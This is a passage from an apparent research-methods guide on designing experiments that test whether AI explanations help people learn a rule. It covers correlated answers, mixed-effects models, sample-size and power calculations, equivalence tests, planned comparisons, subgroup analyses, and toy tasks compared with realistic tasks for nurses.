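Each group of 76 people gives 1,824 answers in a round, 24 per person. One person's answers are correlated, because someone who has misunderstood the rule will get many questions wrong. If that correlation is 0.2, the answers carry as much information as 1,824 / (1 + 23 × 0.2), or about 326, independent answers. An analysis that treats all 1,824 as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is.

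Questions differ too. If an explanation happens to help with a few of the chosen questions, testing more people on the same ones will not show whether it helps with others. The investigators therefore use a model with random effects, which allow for differences between people and between questions:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁·explanation + b₂·placebo + b₃·pre-test + person + question

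The coefficient b₁ is the difference between the explanation group and the self-learners. The "person" term is high for people who do well throughout, and the "question" term is high for easy questions. Another random effect lets the benefit of the explanation vary by question. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used a mixed-effects model to analyze how accurately people understood explanations.

### How many people to recruit

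The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. The investigators decide that an explanation is worth writing if it raises first-round accuracy by at least 8 percentage points. In the pilot, scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, so this difference is half a standard deviation (d = 0.5).

To have an 80 percent chance of reaching p < 0.05, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin that raises the chance from 50 to 80 percent. For two groups of n people, the standard error of d is roughly √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.8² / d². Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, rounds this to an easily remembered rule:

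n per group ≈ 16 / d²

For d = 0.5, each group needs 64 people. The investigators recruit 76 per group so that about 64 remain if 15 percent don't return after a week. Published calculations agree closely with the rule. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) gives 130 people per group for d = 0.35, where the rule gives 131. *The As-If Machine* lists a planned 300 per group for d = 0.23, where the rule gives 302.

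Asking each person more questions can also reduce the number of people needed. Suppose people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 13 points and they answer about 70 percent of questions correctly. Chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 9 points if there are 24 questions, and about 20 points if there are five. Because the variances add, the total standard deviation is about 16 points with 24 questions and 24 points with five. With five questions, a difference of 8 points is only d = 0.33, and each group would need about 147 people.

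The required sample size depends most on the assumed effect. *Sample size calculations*, a medical article, used effects and standard deviations from published blood-pressure trials and got sample sizes from 75 to 4,624 people per group. Kelly and colleagues advise planning for d between 0.3 and 0.4 when there is little earlier evidence, and requiring p < 0.005 for new claims. Following both recommendations requires about 170 to 300 people per group. With 76 per group, the investigators should call a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05 suggestive and try to repeat the result.

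The same calculation shows what a finished study could have found. In the fault-finding study, 40 people learned by themselves and 42 read the expert's explanations. The smallest difference that groups of this size can reliably detect is

d = 2.8 × √(1/40 + 1/42) ≈ 0.62

An experiment with groups of this size would miss a true effect of 0.5 about four times in ten and one of 0.3 about three times in four. Even if the two groups had scored the same, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.43 to +0.43. The null result therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from the expert's explanations. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) similarly concludes that investigators comparing generative models should often read an inconclusive result as a sign of too little data, not as evidence that the models are equally good.

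To show that an explanation makes no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect larger than a chosen limit. With a limit of d = 0.3 and no true difference, this requires about 190 people per group. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey by Peters and colleagues, which found that most user studies of explanations did not justify their sample size and that most generalised beyond the people they had tested.

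### Planned comparisons and subgroups

The experiment compares three groups on six measures: names, times, and accuracy in each of the four rounds of questions. Comparing every pair of groups on every measure takes 18 tests, so about one would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance even if the groups did not differ. Before collecting data, the investigators therefore publish a plan that specifies one main comparison, between the explanation and self-learning groups on accuracy in the first round. The plan also fixes the scoring, exclusions and statistical model. The investigators may run other analyses but must report them as exploratory.

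Testing whether the explanation helps strong map readers more than weak ones requires a much larger sample, because the investigators must compare the benefit in one half of the sample with the benefit in the other. The estimate for each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate because it is based on half as many people, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference between the halves as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people, or 256 per group instead of 64. A difference half that size takes sixteen times as many, or 1,024 per group.

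The test has to compare the benefits for strong and weak readers directly, preferably using the full range of pre-test scores instead of dividing people at the median. A benefit can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two benefits are almost the same size.

Small subgroups also produce exaggerated estimates of effects. The fault-finding study had 56 strong starters, or about 19 per group if they were evenly divided. With groups that small, a difference must be at least 0.66 standard deviations to be significant, so any smaller benefit would go unreported or appear larger than it is. The study's differences of about one standard deviation may well be overestimates.

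### Toy concepts and real ones

The word "dax" is useful because participants have no prior knowledge of it or opinions about it. The investigators know every correct answer, and anyone who can read a map can take part. By contrast, a nurse using a rule about which patients can safely go home already knows part of the rule, may disagree with the rest and can look it up when she needs it. It may also take weeks to find out whether her decision was right.

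A test with nurses allows much less of this control, but it shows whether they would use the rule and notice when it is wrong. Suh and colleagues argue that questions about risks, failures and unusual cases remain unanswered without realistic tasks and the intended users. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests tasks closer to such use, such as finding the cause of a model's error, with and without an explanation, or proposing a way to correct it.

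Finding 64 nurses for each group may be impossible. A study needs fewer if each nurse learns two rules, one with an explanation and one from examples alone, and researchers choose at random which rule to explain. If nurses' scores on the two rules have a correlation of 0.5, about 32 nurses in total would be enough to detect d = 0.5, compared with 128 in two separate groups. The two rules would have to be about equally difficult, and what a nurse learns from the explanation of one could still affect how she studies the other.

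A toy experiment can help to choose an explanation before specialists spend time on it, but the explanation that works best in a toy task about depots may not work best for nurses. A nurse may need only a brief explanation that would confuse a newcomer, because she can connect it with patients she has seen, and she may learn nothing new from one that is clear and complete.
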